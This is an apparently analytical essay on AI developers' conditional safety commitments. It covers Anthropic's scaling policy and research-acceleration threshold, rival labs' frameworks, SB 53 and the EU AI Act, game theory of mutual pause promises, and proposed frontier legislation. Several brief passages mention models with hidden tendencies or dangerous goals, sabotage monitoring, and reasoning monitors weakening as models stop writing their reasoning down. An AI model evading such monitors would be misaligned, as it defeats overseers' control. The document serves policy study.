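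The argument was still going in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, listed the loss of the unilateral commitments among the actions that made him question what Anthropic stands for. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei replied with his own list, which included supporting California's AI safety law and delaying the release of the model Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices required substantial sacrifices. They are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, but weaker evidence of whether it would do so in the future when more money is at stake and it has promised nothing.

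### The first threshold under the new policy

One capability in the new policy is AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In Version 3.4, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

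On 10 February 2026, two weeks before Version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for automated research. It added that this threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so required judgments that were more subjective than it would like.

By the summer the margin was very small. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR reviewed the unredacted version and, according to Zinner, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had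 not.

A gap of 0.03 is surely smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a company must stop for months. This supports Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous thresholds.

Anthropic had also revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the report covers. It clarified that a steady or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend might well continue without speeding up. The distinction is sensible, but the pledge is weaker because Anthropic can redefine the trigger while its own models are approaching it.

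On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research rather than a single model. Outsiders can't easily check the announcement, because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it.

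The policy does not require Anthropic to stop at this point. The company plans to keep comprehensive records of its AI development and search them for signs of sabotage, pursue ambitious security research, test its models for hidden tendencies and publish its findings for outside review. It recommends that the industry do more, including making a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model. But Anthropic has promised to delay until it can make such an argument only if it has a clear lead over its competitors. It has since adopted a 14-day wait before new frontier models help to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), though Version 3.4 did not call for it.

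Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, for AI that causes a dramatic acceleration in progress. If that text had remained in force, reaching the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to have the required safeguards ready or to pause, unless it invoked the footnote. But Anthropic might not have reached the same finding under the old policy, because the two thresholds are worded differently and this obligation would have given it a strong reason not to.

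This last point favours the new policy. After removing the duty to pause, Anthropic declared a threshold met based on a forecast, earlier than a test of its existing models would have required. The new policy may have made the company more candid. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks to investors, so the prospectus doesn't show that the policy was the cause.

### What other developers promised

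The Seoul commitments of May 2024 seemed to turn Anthropic's kind of pledge into an industry norm. Version 3.0 fits Anthropic's own Seoul promise poorly, because it lets the company continue development when absolute risk is high, partly on the grounds that other developers are dangerous too. Anthropic explained the change publicly, as the Seoul text requires, but nobody is responsible for judging whether that is enough.

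The other large developers put the Seoul promise into their frameworks in quite different ways. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, came closest to the original RSP. It required safeguards before release for "High" capabilities, and during development as well for "Critical" ones. For a Critical capability, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security.

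The same document allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if it confirmed that another developer had released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than a simple right to match competitors, but the last one is relative. If Birch dropped all its safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still meet that condition.

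Under Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, if a model approached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional measures such as more precise tests. Because the company could choose the additional measures instead of a pause, this was not a firm promise to stop. In the February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind added that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

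Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also of February 2025, made the bluntest pledge, which was to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. The framework needed no separate escape clause because its definition of the threshold already provided one. A model reached the threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, meaning one that people could not bring about with existing tools. Suppose Birch releases a model that can guide a terrorist through making a pathogen. Alder's equally dangerous model then no longer enables anything unique, so Alder would not have to stop under a definition like Meta's. Because the comparison with competitors is part of how risk is measured, a reader looking for exceptions could easily miss it.

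xAI's framework of August 2025 relied mainly on limits for deployed systems. One was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the requests that the company classes as restricted. This is admirably specific, and an outsider with access could check it. But a limit on what a model tells its users does little about a model that is dangerous during training or in use inside the company.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP broke less with industry practice than it appears to when the RSP is read alone. In their 2025 texts, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had already made their promises to stop depend in some way on what other developers did. Companies revise these documents often, so any of these clauses may change, as Anthropic's did.

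### Does the law hold developers to their frameworks?

Two laws now give such documents some legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If Alder promises in its framework to stop training when a model fails a certain test, and then continues anyway, it has broken the law.

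California's law requires developers to describe how they assess and reduce risk, but it leaves the substance largely to them and does not require a promise to stop. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore punish a company for ignoring its promise to stop, but a company that first deletes the promise and explains why has probably complied. A $1 million penalty may also cost a developer with billions of dollars in revenue less than a day's delay would.

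European law goes further in substance. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, and fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

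This is the closest any of these texts comes to a legally backed risk limit. Its weakness is that each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although the EU's AI Office can challenge them. If Alder accepted a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, the dispute would be about whether a regulator could force it to choose a lower figure.

Developers can also choose which of their promises these laws cover. Anthropic addresses the legal requirements through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its RSP, and describes the RSP as voluntary. SB 53's duty to comply may therefore not cover a commitment that appears only in the RSP, although the law also prohibits some false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

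Mowshowitz reports Calvin's criticism that the compliance framework is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions on internal deployment, meaning the use of a model within the company. The threshold that Anthropic says it has met concerns this kind of use, because a model can speed up AI research within the company for months before any customer has access to it.

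## What does a promise to stop if rivals stop commit a developer to?

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each publicly promise to stop training larger models if the other stops. Both can keep training them without breaking their promises, because each promised to stop only if the other did.

| Alder | Birch | Alder's promise | Birch's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | Kept | Kept |
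| Races | Races | Kept | Kept |
| Stops | Races | Kept | Broken |
| Races | Stops | Broken | Kept |

Two companies that each promise to stop if the other does are committed only to both stopping or both continuing. Since both are racing when they sign, they can keep racing for years without breaking their promises.

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each promise to stop if the other does. These promises have some value, because if Alder stopped first, Birch would have to stop too or break its word, and the same is true in reverse. Either company can therefore start a joint stop by going first. But neither has promised to go first, and the one that does will fall behind its rival if the rival was lying.

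### Closing the gap

Developers can fix this by making each promise depend on something that can happen before anyone stops, such as a signature. Alder could write, "We will stop on 1 March if Birch has signed this same promise by 28 February." Once both have signed, each must stop on 1 March. If both are still racing on 2 March, both have broken their promises, so the first row of the table is now the only outcome in which both keep them.

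For a larger group, the promise can take effect once a minimum number of developers have signed, much as many treaties enter into force after a set number of ratifications. If the minimum is four out of five, the first company to sign risks little, because it owes nothing until three others have joined. Requiring all five to sign would prevent any developer from being left out, but it would also give the most reluctant one a veto. With a minimum of four, the fifth may continue development.

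A neutral auditor helps when developers disagree about whether the condition has been met. Birch might say it has stopped while it continues training and calls the work research, or Alder might pretend to doubt Birch so that it can keep going. If both have agreed to stop on the day the auditor declares the condition met, neither can rely on its own reading of the evidence. The auditor still needs some way to check what the companies are doing.

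These devices determine when a stop begins, but the companies must also agree on how it ends. If Alder has promised to stop only for as long as Birch does, Birch can release Alder from its promise by restarting, so the joint stop lasts only as long as the less patient company wants.

### When is stopping worth it?

A developer may break even a well-drafted promise. Whether it wants to keep the promise depends on how it values the possible outcomes, as a simple game illustrates. The scores below are invented and represent how good a developer considers each outcome, counting both its commercial position and the risk of catastrophe.

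Each company scores 4 if both stop and 2 if both race. A company that stops alone scores 0, because its rival builds the dangerous model anyway and takes its customers. The remaining score, for racing while the rival has stopped, matters most.

Suppose Alder values racing while Birch stops at 3. Alder would enjoy the lead, but it prefers the safer world in which both have stopped, which it values at 4. It values both racing at 2 and stopping alone at 0. Let *p* be the chance that Birch stops. Alder's expected value is 4*p* if it stops and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if it races. Stopping is therefore better when *p* is above 2/3. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side wants to cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will.

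In this game, a promise can change the outcome even if there is no penalty for breaking it, but only if the other developer believes it. If Alder thinks Birch has a 50 per cent chance of stopping, racing has a higher expected payoff than stopping (2.5 against 2). If a public pledge from Birch raises Alder's estimate to 75 per cent, stopping has the higher expected payoff (3 against 2.75).

Now suppose that racing against a stopped rival scores 5, because Alder values the lead more than the extra safety. Racing then has an expected score of 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* expected from stopping, for any *p*. Even if Alder is certain that Birch will stop, it scores 5 by racing and only 4 by stopping. Birch reasons the same way, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and score 2 when they could both have stopped and scored 4.

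A promise to stop if the rival stops forbids racing against a stopped rival, the choice worth 5 points, so a penalty for breaking the promise can change the developer's incentives. If fines, lost customers and resignations after a breach would reduce Alder's payoff by 2 points, racing against a stopped Birch is worth 3 points again. Alder then stops if it is more than two-thirds sure that Birch will stop.

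A penalty is much less useful if a third developer, Cedar, will never stop, because Cedar catches up while Alder and Birch are stopped. Suppose a joint stop is therefore worth only 1.5 to each of them, and the other scores are the same as in the first game. Stopping then has an expected score of 1.5*p*, while racing still has 2 + *p*, so racing again has the higher expected score at every value of *p*.

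| Game | Both stop | Both race | Stop alone | Race against a stopped rival | Alder's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Stop if Birch's chance of stopping is above 2/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Race |
| Cedar never stops | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Race |

The same choice is best in the last two rows, but for different reasons. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder and Birch would sign a contract that a court could enforce, because it would raise their payoffs from 2 to 4. With Cedar in the race, the same contract would lower their payoffs from 2 to 1.5, so they would refuse it even if enforcement were perfect.

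The harm Cedar does depends on how far behind it is and how long the stop lasts. Suppose a stop by Alder and Birch is worth 4 if Cedar fails to overtake them and nothing if it succeeds, with the other scores unchanged. The figure of 1.5 then corresponds to a 62.5 per cent chance that Cedar overtakes them. If the chance is below 25 per cent, the stop is worth more than 3 and the two companies are still in an assurance game. Between 25 and 50 per cent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 50 per cent, they would rather have no agreement. A longer stop gives Cedar more time to overtake, so a three-month stop could make sense even if a two-year stop would be foolish.

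### Which game are AI companies playing?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a company or country that slows alone risks defeat. That description also fits the assurance game, and stopping alone has a payoff of 0 in all three of the games above. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if a developer would still choose to race if it knew that its rivals had stopped.

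The same ambiguity affects "Pacing the Frontier", a petition signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. According to Axios, the signatories acknowledge that no company can realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". They are well placed to know this, but the petition doesn't show what their employers would do if competitors did stop.

Karnofsky strongly disagrees with the prisoner's dilemma reading. When Anthropic released Version 3.0, he wrote that some companies not far behind the frontier would see another developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He did not name them, and he accepted that this could change. His view is closest to the game with Cedar, in which a promise between the leaders is not worth making.

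A company that would exploit one rival's pause might still join a pause that covered everyone and carried penalties. Such a company would be an ordinary player in a prisoner's dilemma, and the right contract could get it to join. Karnofsky's argument is strongest against stopping alone. He also wrote that he would not want Anthropic to continue with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative, which suggests that he would value a joint stop if he thought one was possible.

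The Cedar that worries Amodei is an authoritarian state, which he thinks must not be allowed to build AI first. If his estimate of China's lag is right, the leading US companies could stop for two or three months and keep most of their lead, but stopping for a year would probably use it up. Even the short stop would have to include nearly all the US companies, because they are much closer to one another than to China.

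But Amodei has other reasons for thinking a pause undesirable. He expects great benefits from AI and believes that companies can build it safely. Someone with these beliefs might score a joint stop below 2 even if every developer took part. The game assumes that both companies prefer stopping together to racing together. If they don't, a start date or an auditor won't help.

Karnofsky argues that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a joint stop. A company that is far behind gains from a joint stop whatever it thinks about safety, because the leader's advantage stops growing, so its offer is weak evidence that it cares about the danger. The leader gives up more by stopping, so its offer should persuade more people. But this argument also gives every developer a reason to get ahead before offering to stop, and gives the leader a reason to wait until its lead is more secure.

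### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three commitments that depend on how capable or how careful competitors are.

| Scenario | Evidence required | Must Anthropic delay? | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Yes, until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic |
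| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Yes, until its own safeguards match theirs, as far as it can tell | Anthropic |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily | Anthropic |

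A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The first scenario applies if Anthropic has such a model or will imminently develop one.

**Anthropic in the lead.** This is the strictest of the three. Besides state-backed teams, Anthropic's argument would have to cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the models have dangerous goals.

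Anthropic can get out of this commitment more easily than it can become bound by it. The company becomes bound only if it rules out models that rivals are still training or using only in-house, but it can get out just by changing its mind about its lead. Anthropic does not define "soon" or "significant", so a lead of three months might or might not count.

Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met the research threshold may satisfy the first half of the condition, depending on how soon the models it expects will arrive. The second half is probably not met, because the leading US companies are so close together that it is hard to see how Anthropic could have clear evidence that none of the others will soon catch up. The company's strongest promise to delay therefore seems to apply only when competition is weak.

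**Competitors have strong safety measures.** This commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor has such measures, so one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. Suppose there are four careful competitors, and Anthropic has an 80 per cent chance of obtaining strong evidence about each. If those chances are independent, it will have evidence about all four only 41 per cent of the time (0.8^4). In the other 59 per cent of cases, this commitment does not bind Anthropic, even though all four competitors have safety measures worth matching.

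If every developer adopted the commitment, it would also have the same gap as the promises at the start of this section. When no company can show that catastrophic risk is contained, none has careful competitors to match, so all of them can run unsafe systems without breaking their word.

One careful company would not be enough to change this. Suppose Alder can make the argument but Birch and Cedar can't. Birch must match its competitors only if all of them are careful, and Cedar isn't, so the promise requires nothing of Birch. It requires nothing of Cedar either, because Birch isn't careful. The promise starts to bind only when all but one of the companies are careful.

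A single competitor can trigger Anthropic's "general upleveling" commitment, which applies to its current models as well as highly capable ones. If OpenAI found a much better way of blocking requests for help with biological weapons, and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match it. Williams and Freund think the commitment is a valuable addition and encourage other companies to adopt it. But Anthropic does not promise to delay anything in the meantime, and it has no duty to match a safeguard that would cost it much more than it cost the competitor.

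### Who decides, and what happens when nobody knows

Anthropic names no outside judge for any of the three scenarios. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on risk assessments and the resulting development plans, and the officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy. Roughly once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but the firm would not have to decide whether Anthropic was right about its competitors.

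If Anthropic thinks the risk from AI across the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it must describe in its Risk Reports what it knows about those developers' capabilities and safeguards. Critics could then challenge that account, though only after Anthropic had reached its own conclusion.

Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will then have to use its best judgment. This makes the policy's default very important, and Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed it. The company used to start with strict safeguards, which the escape clause allowed it to lower. It now starts with weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

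If Anthropic couldn't tell what its competitors were doing, the earlier policy would have kept the strict safeguards in place, because Anthropic would have had no grounds for lowering them, whereas the present policy doesn't require Anthropic to raise its safeguards in that situation. The two versions might lead to the same result if everyone had perfect information, but AI developers normally don't know what their competitors are doing.

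Karnofsky has considered the opposite burden of proof, under which Anthropic would commit to pause unless it had positive evidence about its competitors. He warns that this could force the company into a major sacrifice that nobody, inside or outside it, thought was a good idea. That is a fair worry about a single developer acting alone. It also gives developers a reason to provide one another with better evidence, since a promise that depends on what competitors do can't be much stronger than the information available about them.

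He describes the appendix as an attempt to signal intentions and does not claim that it solves the problem. He thinks robust coordination between developers would need a different kind of mechanism. He considers the benefits and drawbacks of the current text fairly small, though it might still help in some circumstances. If Anthropic found strong assurance against catastrophes from misaligned AI, he expects that it would publicise the evidence or offer to share it privately with the relevant parties. If all the relevant companies did the same, he thinks such commitments could do a lot to prevent a race to the bottom.

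Version 3.1 spelled out that Anthropic is free to pause in other cases, but a competitor can't plan its own pause around that freedom, because Anthropic could also choose not to pause.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

An older promise, in OpenAI's Charter, does not require the rival to stop. In this statement of its principles, OpenAI worries that the last stage of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people) might leave no time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

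This avoids the gap in mutual promises, because OpenAI would not have to wait for the other project to stop. It also reduces the number of companies racing. If Birch had made OpenAI's promise, and accepted that Alder was careful and close to success, Birch would stop and the combined risk of catastrophe would fall from 6.9 per cent to Alder's 2 per cent. With nobody close behind it, Alder might also take more time.

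However, Alder would not have to take more time. The promise removes a competitor but does not limit the risk the remaining project may take, so it would not hold Alder to a limit of one in a thousand. It also does nothing if the leading company is careless. If Birch were ahead and Alder had made the promise, Alder could keep racing on the grounds that Birch was not safety-conscious.

OpenAI leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", but suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is more definite than anything in Anthropic's appendix, but OpenAI names no outside judge to make the forecast. It could decline to help a rival by concluding that the rival's chance was only 45 per cent, that the rival was not careful enough, or that OpenAI would get there first. With billions of dollars at stake, it would have a financial incentive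 to reach at least one of these conclusions.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the Charter's clause in softer terms, as assisting other organisations "to advance safety" instead of racing with them late in AGI development. Under that description, OpenAI might share safety research with a rival, whereas the Charter refers to assisting the rival's whole project.

It is also unclear how far the promise still applies. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April by OpenAI's chief executive, contains no such clause and does not mention the Charter. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That could describe a joint pause, but it is a prediction, with no trigger and no promise to stop competing. Altman also promises to be open about when and why OpenAI's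 principles change, so the company could easily say whether the Charter's commitment still stands.

### A pledge by researchers

Employees could also make a conditional promise without their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, describes a pledge for researchers that would take effect if "at least N employees from each of the frontier AI labs internationally" sign it. The signatories would then spend at least K months doing no work that advances AI capabilities. They could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research.

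The proposal is aimed at seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It leaves N and K open, and the first step would be to survey employees to find out whether any version would attract them. If one did, researchers would prove where they worked and then sign with their real names on a secure website. The site would publish a running total for each company, labelled only as "Org. A", "Org. B" and so on. It would keep the names secret unless every company reached N, and then publish them all.

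This pledge uses the minimum-number device described earlier. It takes effect only once enough people have signed, so nobody has to stop work first. Keeping the names secret protects people whose employers might punish them for signing, and publishing them at the end makes it harder for a signatory to back out quietly. The running totals would let people see when to prepare.

Running totals might also prompt signatories to withdraw as the total nears N. The author thinks signatories need a way to withdraw if their circumstances change, and they would certainly have to withdraw if they left the company. But a researcher who signed as a gesture when the total was 20 might reconsider when it was 98 and N was 100. A rule against withdrawals once every company had reached, say, 90 per cent of N would help, but it might put people off signing.

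Requiring N signatures at every company is very demanding. If each of the seven independently has a 70 per cent chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven do is about 8 per cent (0.7^7). Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise it to about 17 per cent, but would leave them free to continue. The author asks whether a version without Chinese researchers would still be worthwhile, which is the problem of Cedar again. A commenter on the proposal estimates that the companies he trusts least are two to five months behind the leaders, and concludes that a year-long pause would need people from xAI to take part.

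Signatories also face serious personal risks. They could lose their jobs, and some could not afford months without pay. Many researchers at US companies are foreign citizens, and those on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny. Proving where a signatory works is also risky, and the author doubts that any method of verifying a work email address is completely safe.

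The proposal is inspired by biologists who agreed to halt work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in living things. They had pioneered this research and stopped because they could not rule out a catastrophe. The comparison is encouraging, but AI researchers work for companies that have billions of dollars at stake in the next model and can continue without some of their staff.

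Even if the pledge took effect, it would not bind any company to stop. An employer could move other staff onto the work, hire replacements, or rely more on its own models. Axios reports that Anthropic disclosed its Claude models were already writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code. The proposal's author believes that companies still need their researchers and that a walkout would slow them down, but accepts that researchers may be running out of time to have a major impact.

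The author hopes the pledge would be useful even if it never took effect. A high total would show governments that many researchers were willing to make a sacrifice, which is stronger evidence of concern than signing an open letter. The author also thinks a low total would help the case for regulation by showing that governments can't rely on researchers to act. This second argument is less convincing, because an opponent of regulation could read a low total as a sign that the people who know the technology best are not very worried about it.

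## What do executives commit to when they say they would welcome a slowdown or regulation?

Researchers can refuse to work on a model, but executives decide whether their company trains it. During 2026 the heads of several frontier developers said they would welcome a slower pace, a pause or stricter laws. Asking what a company would have to do if nobody else acted helps show what such a statement commits it to.

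Suppose Alder's chief executive says, "It would be better if the whole industry slowed down." That is a wish, and Alder can keep training at full speed. "Congress should make every developer slow down" is a recommendation to government, and Alder can still train at full speed until Congress acts. "We will slow down if Birch does" is a conditional promise, which requires nothing of Alder unless Birch slows down. An unconditional promise, such as "We will wait two weeks before using a new model in our research", commits Alder regardless of what happens elsewhere.

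Wishes and recommendations still have some value, because an executive who has publicly asked for a law will find it awkward to lobby against it later. But asking Congress for a law doesn't help Alder meet an absolute safety standard in the meantime.

### From January to July

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reportedly said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if everyone else joined it. That condition is very demanding, and supporting a pause falls short of promising to stop Google DeepMind's own training once the others had stopped. His answer still suggests that he would rather see everyone stop than everyone race, a preference that any joint stop requires.

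Mowshowitz (thezvi) would also like Amodei to say whether he would support a universal pause. Amodei objects to a pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but that objection would not apply if those states paused too. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would still oppose a universal pause, because of AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. If so, Mowshowitz wants him to say so openly.

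In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of pausing. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the technology blog Tech Trenches, describes the company's pledge that month as a promise to pause only if every rival did the same, which "never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The criticism is fair as long as each rival decides for itself, but a law that stopped all of them at once would meet the condition. That may be why Anthropic later called for legislation.

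The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came from employees, who could not commit their companies to anything, but it gave the later debate its name. Amodei links to the letter's website when he introduces the phrase in his September essay.

### The September essay and the replies

The three steps in that essay commit Anthropic to very different things. In the first, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei writes that Anthropic is "unilaterally committing to this step now". In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says this will sometimes need government support. In the third, democratic governments try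 to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic therefore promised unconditionally to let outsiders watch, but made only recommendations about slowing down. Being watched could still lead to a slower pace. In a CBS interview that 龙玥 recounts in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, Amodei suggested that evaluators could tell companies the fastest pace at which evaluation can keep up, which might help set a speed limit. But he did not promise to follow such advice.

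Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Taken alone, that is a wish, but he also promised that OpenAI would let independent evaluators in, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Hassabis expressed support, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", but neither statement obliged a company to do anything. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company can pace its research and still release models, so the releases don't contradict Hassabis's statement, but they aren't a sign of a slowdown either.

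Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators. Mowshowitz says both companies are doing good things in this area, but that neither gives evaluators the full access it promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

In the White House accord of 29 September, the six companies also made promises rather than expressing wishes, since they agreed to internal controls and outside assessments without waiting for anyone else. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. More importantly for a safety standard, the promises concern how a company organises itself. Alder could keep them by writing the controls, hiring the assessor and setting up the board committee, and still train its 2 per cent model.

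### The law that Amodei proposes

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, offers "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", which would cover companies at or near the frontier and exempt smaller ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe the outline's five principles in detail. The last column of the table shows how much Anthropic commits to without a law.

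| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before training a new frontier model and before using it in-house, as well as before release; public reports of serious incidents | Publishes Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Testing and audits | Tests by a government agency or a licensed body; power to block release, training or internal use | Has agreed to outside assessment by METR |
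| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier developer | Has begun working with evaluators |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successors | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing | Power to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety | Has postponed one training run by at least six weeks |

If this were law, Alder would have to assess its next model's alignment, monitoring and security before training began. Government or licensed testers would examine the model for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If they found a risk society should not accept, the regulator could stop the training run or forbid Alder to use the model even inside the company. If the model passed and was much more capable than earlier ones, Alder could use it for safety work at once but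 would have to wait before using it to improve later models, and an agency could extend the wait.

Control over training and internal use is the biggest change, because a rule that applies only at release comes too late for a model already speeding up research inside the company.

The blocking power also comes closer to an absolute bar than anything Anthropic has promised on its own. A regulator could stop Alder's model because of its 2 per cent risk, whatever Birch was doing, and could stop Birch's 5 per cent model too, so that neither company lost ground to the other by complying. But the bar's strictness would depend on the numbers, and Amodei gives none. He prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power and would leave a qualified agency to set them. If that agency accepted risks of 5 per cent, both companies could continue.

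Mowshowitz supports the first two principles but doubts that they would constrain developers much. The major developers already test their models, and he can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they wanted to. He says the same of Anthropic, which already writes a document to satisfy California's law in addition to its RSP. A regulator with the power to block training could demand more, but only if the law defined what counted as a failure.

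### How much time would the wait buy?

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would stop each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next and give people time to study the new model. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment.

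The wait he proposes would probably gain much less time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

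In these results, lengthening the wait from 14 to 60 days adds 89 days of delay, or nearly two days for each extra day of waiting. If that ratio held for longer waits, the 90-day version would delay superintelligence by about six months, and a full year's delay would take a wait of about six months after every new frontier model. These figures come from one forecasting model and could easily be wrong. But the reason for the small effect doesn't depend on the model's details, and a regulator that wanted Amodei's extra year would probably need to use the power to extend the wait.

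### OpenAI's capability steps

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. Amodei's waiting period ends after a set number of days unless an agency extends it, whereas a developer at one of OpenAI's thresholds could continue only when it had evidence that its safeguards were sufficient.

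Altman and Brockman would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text; lower is better. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the words that come next in a passage, its perplexity is (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n). Suppose it assigns three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

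For the first threshold, they would ask whether the developer can monitor its model. Researchers now do this partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman said this method may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

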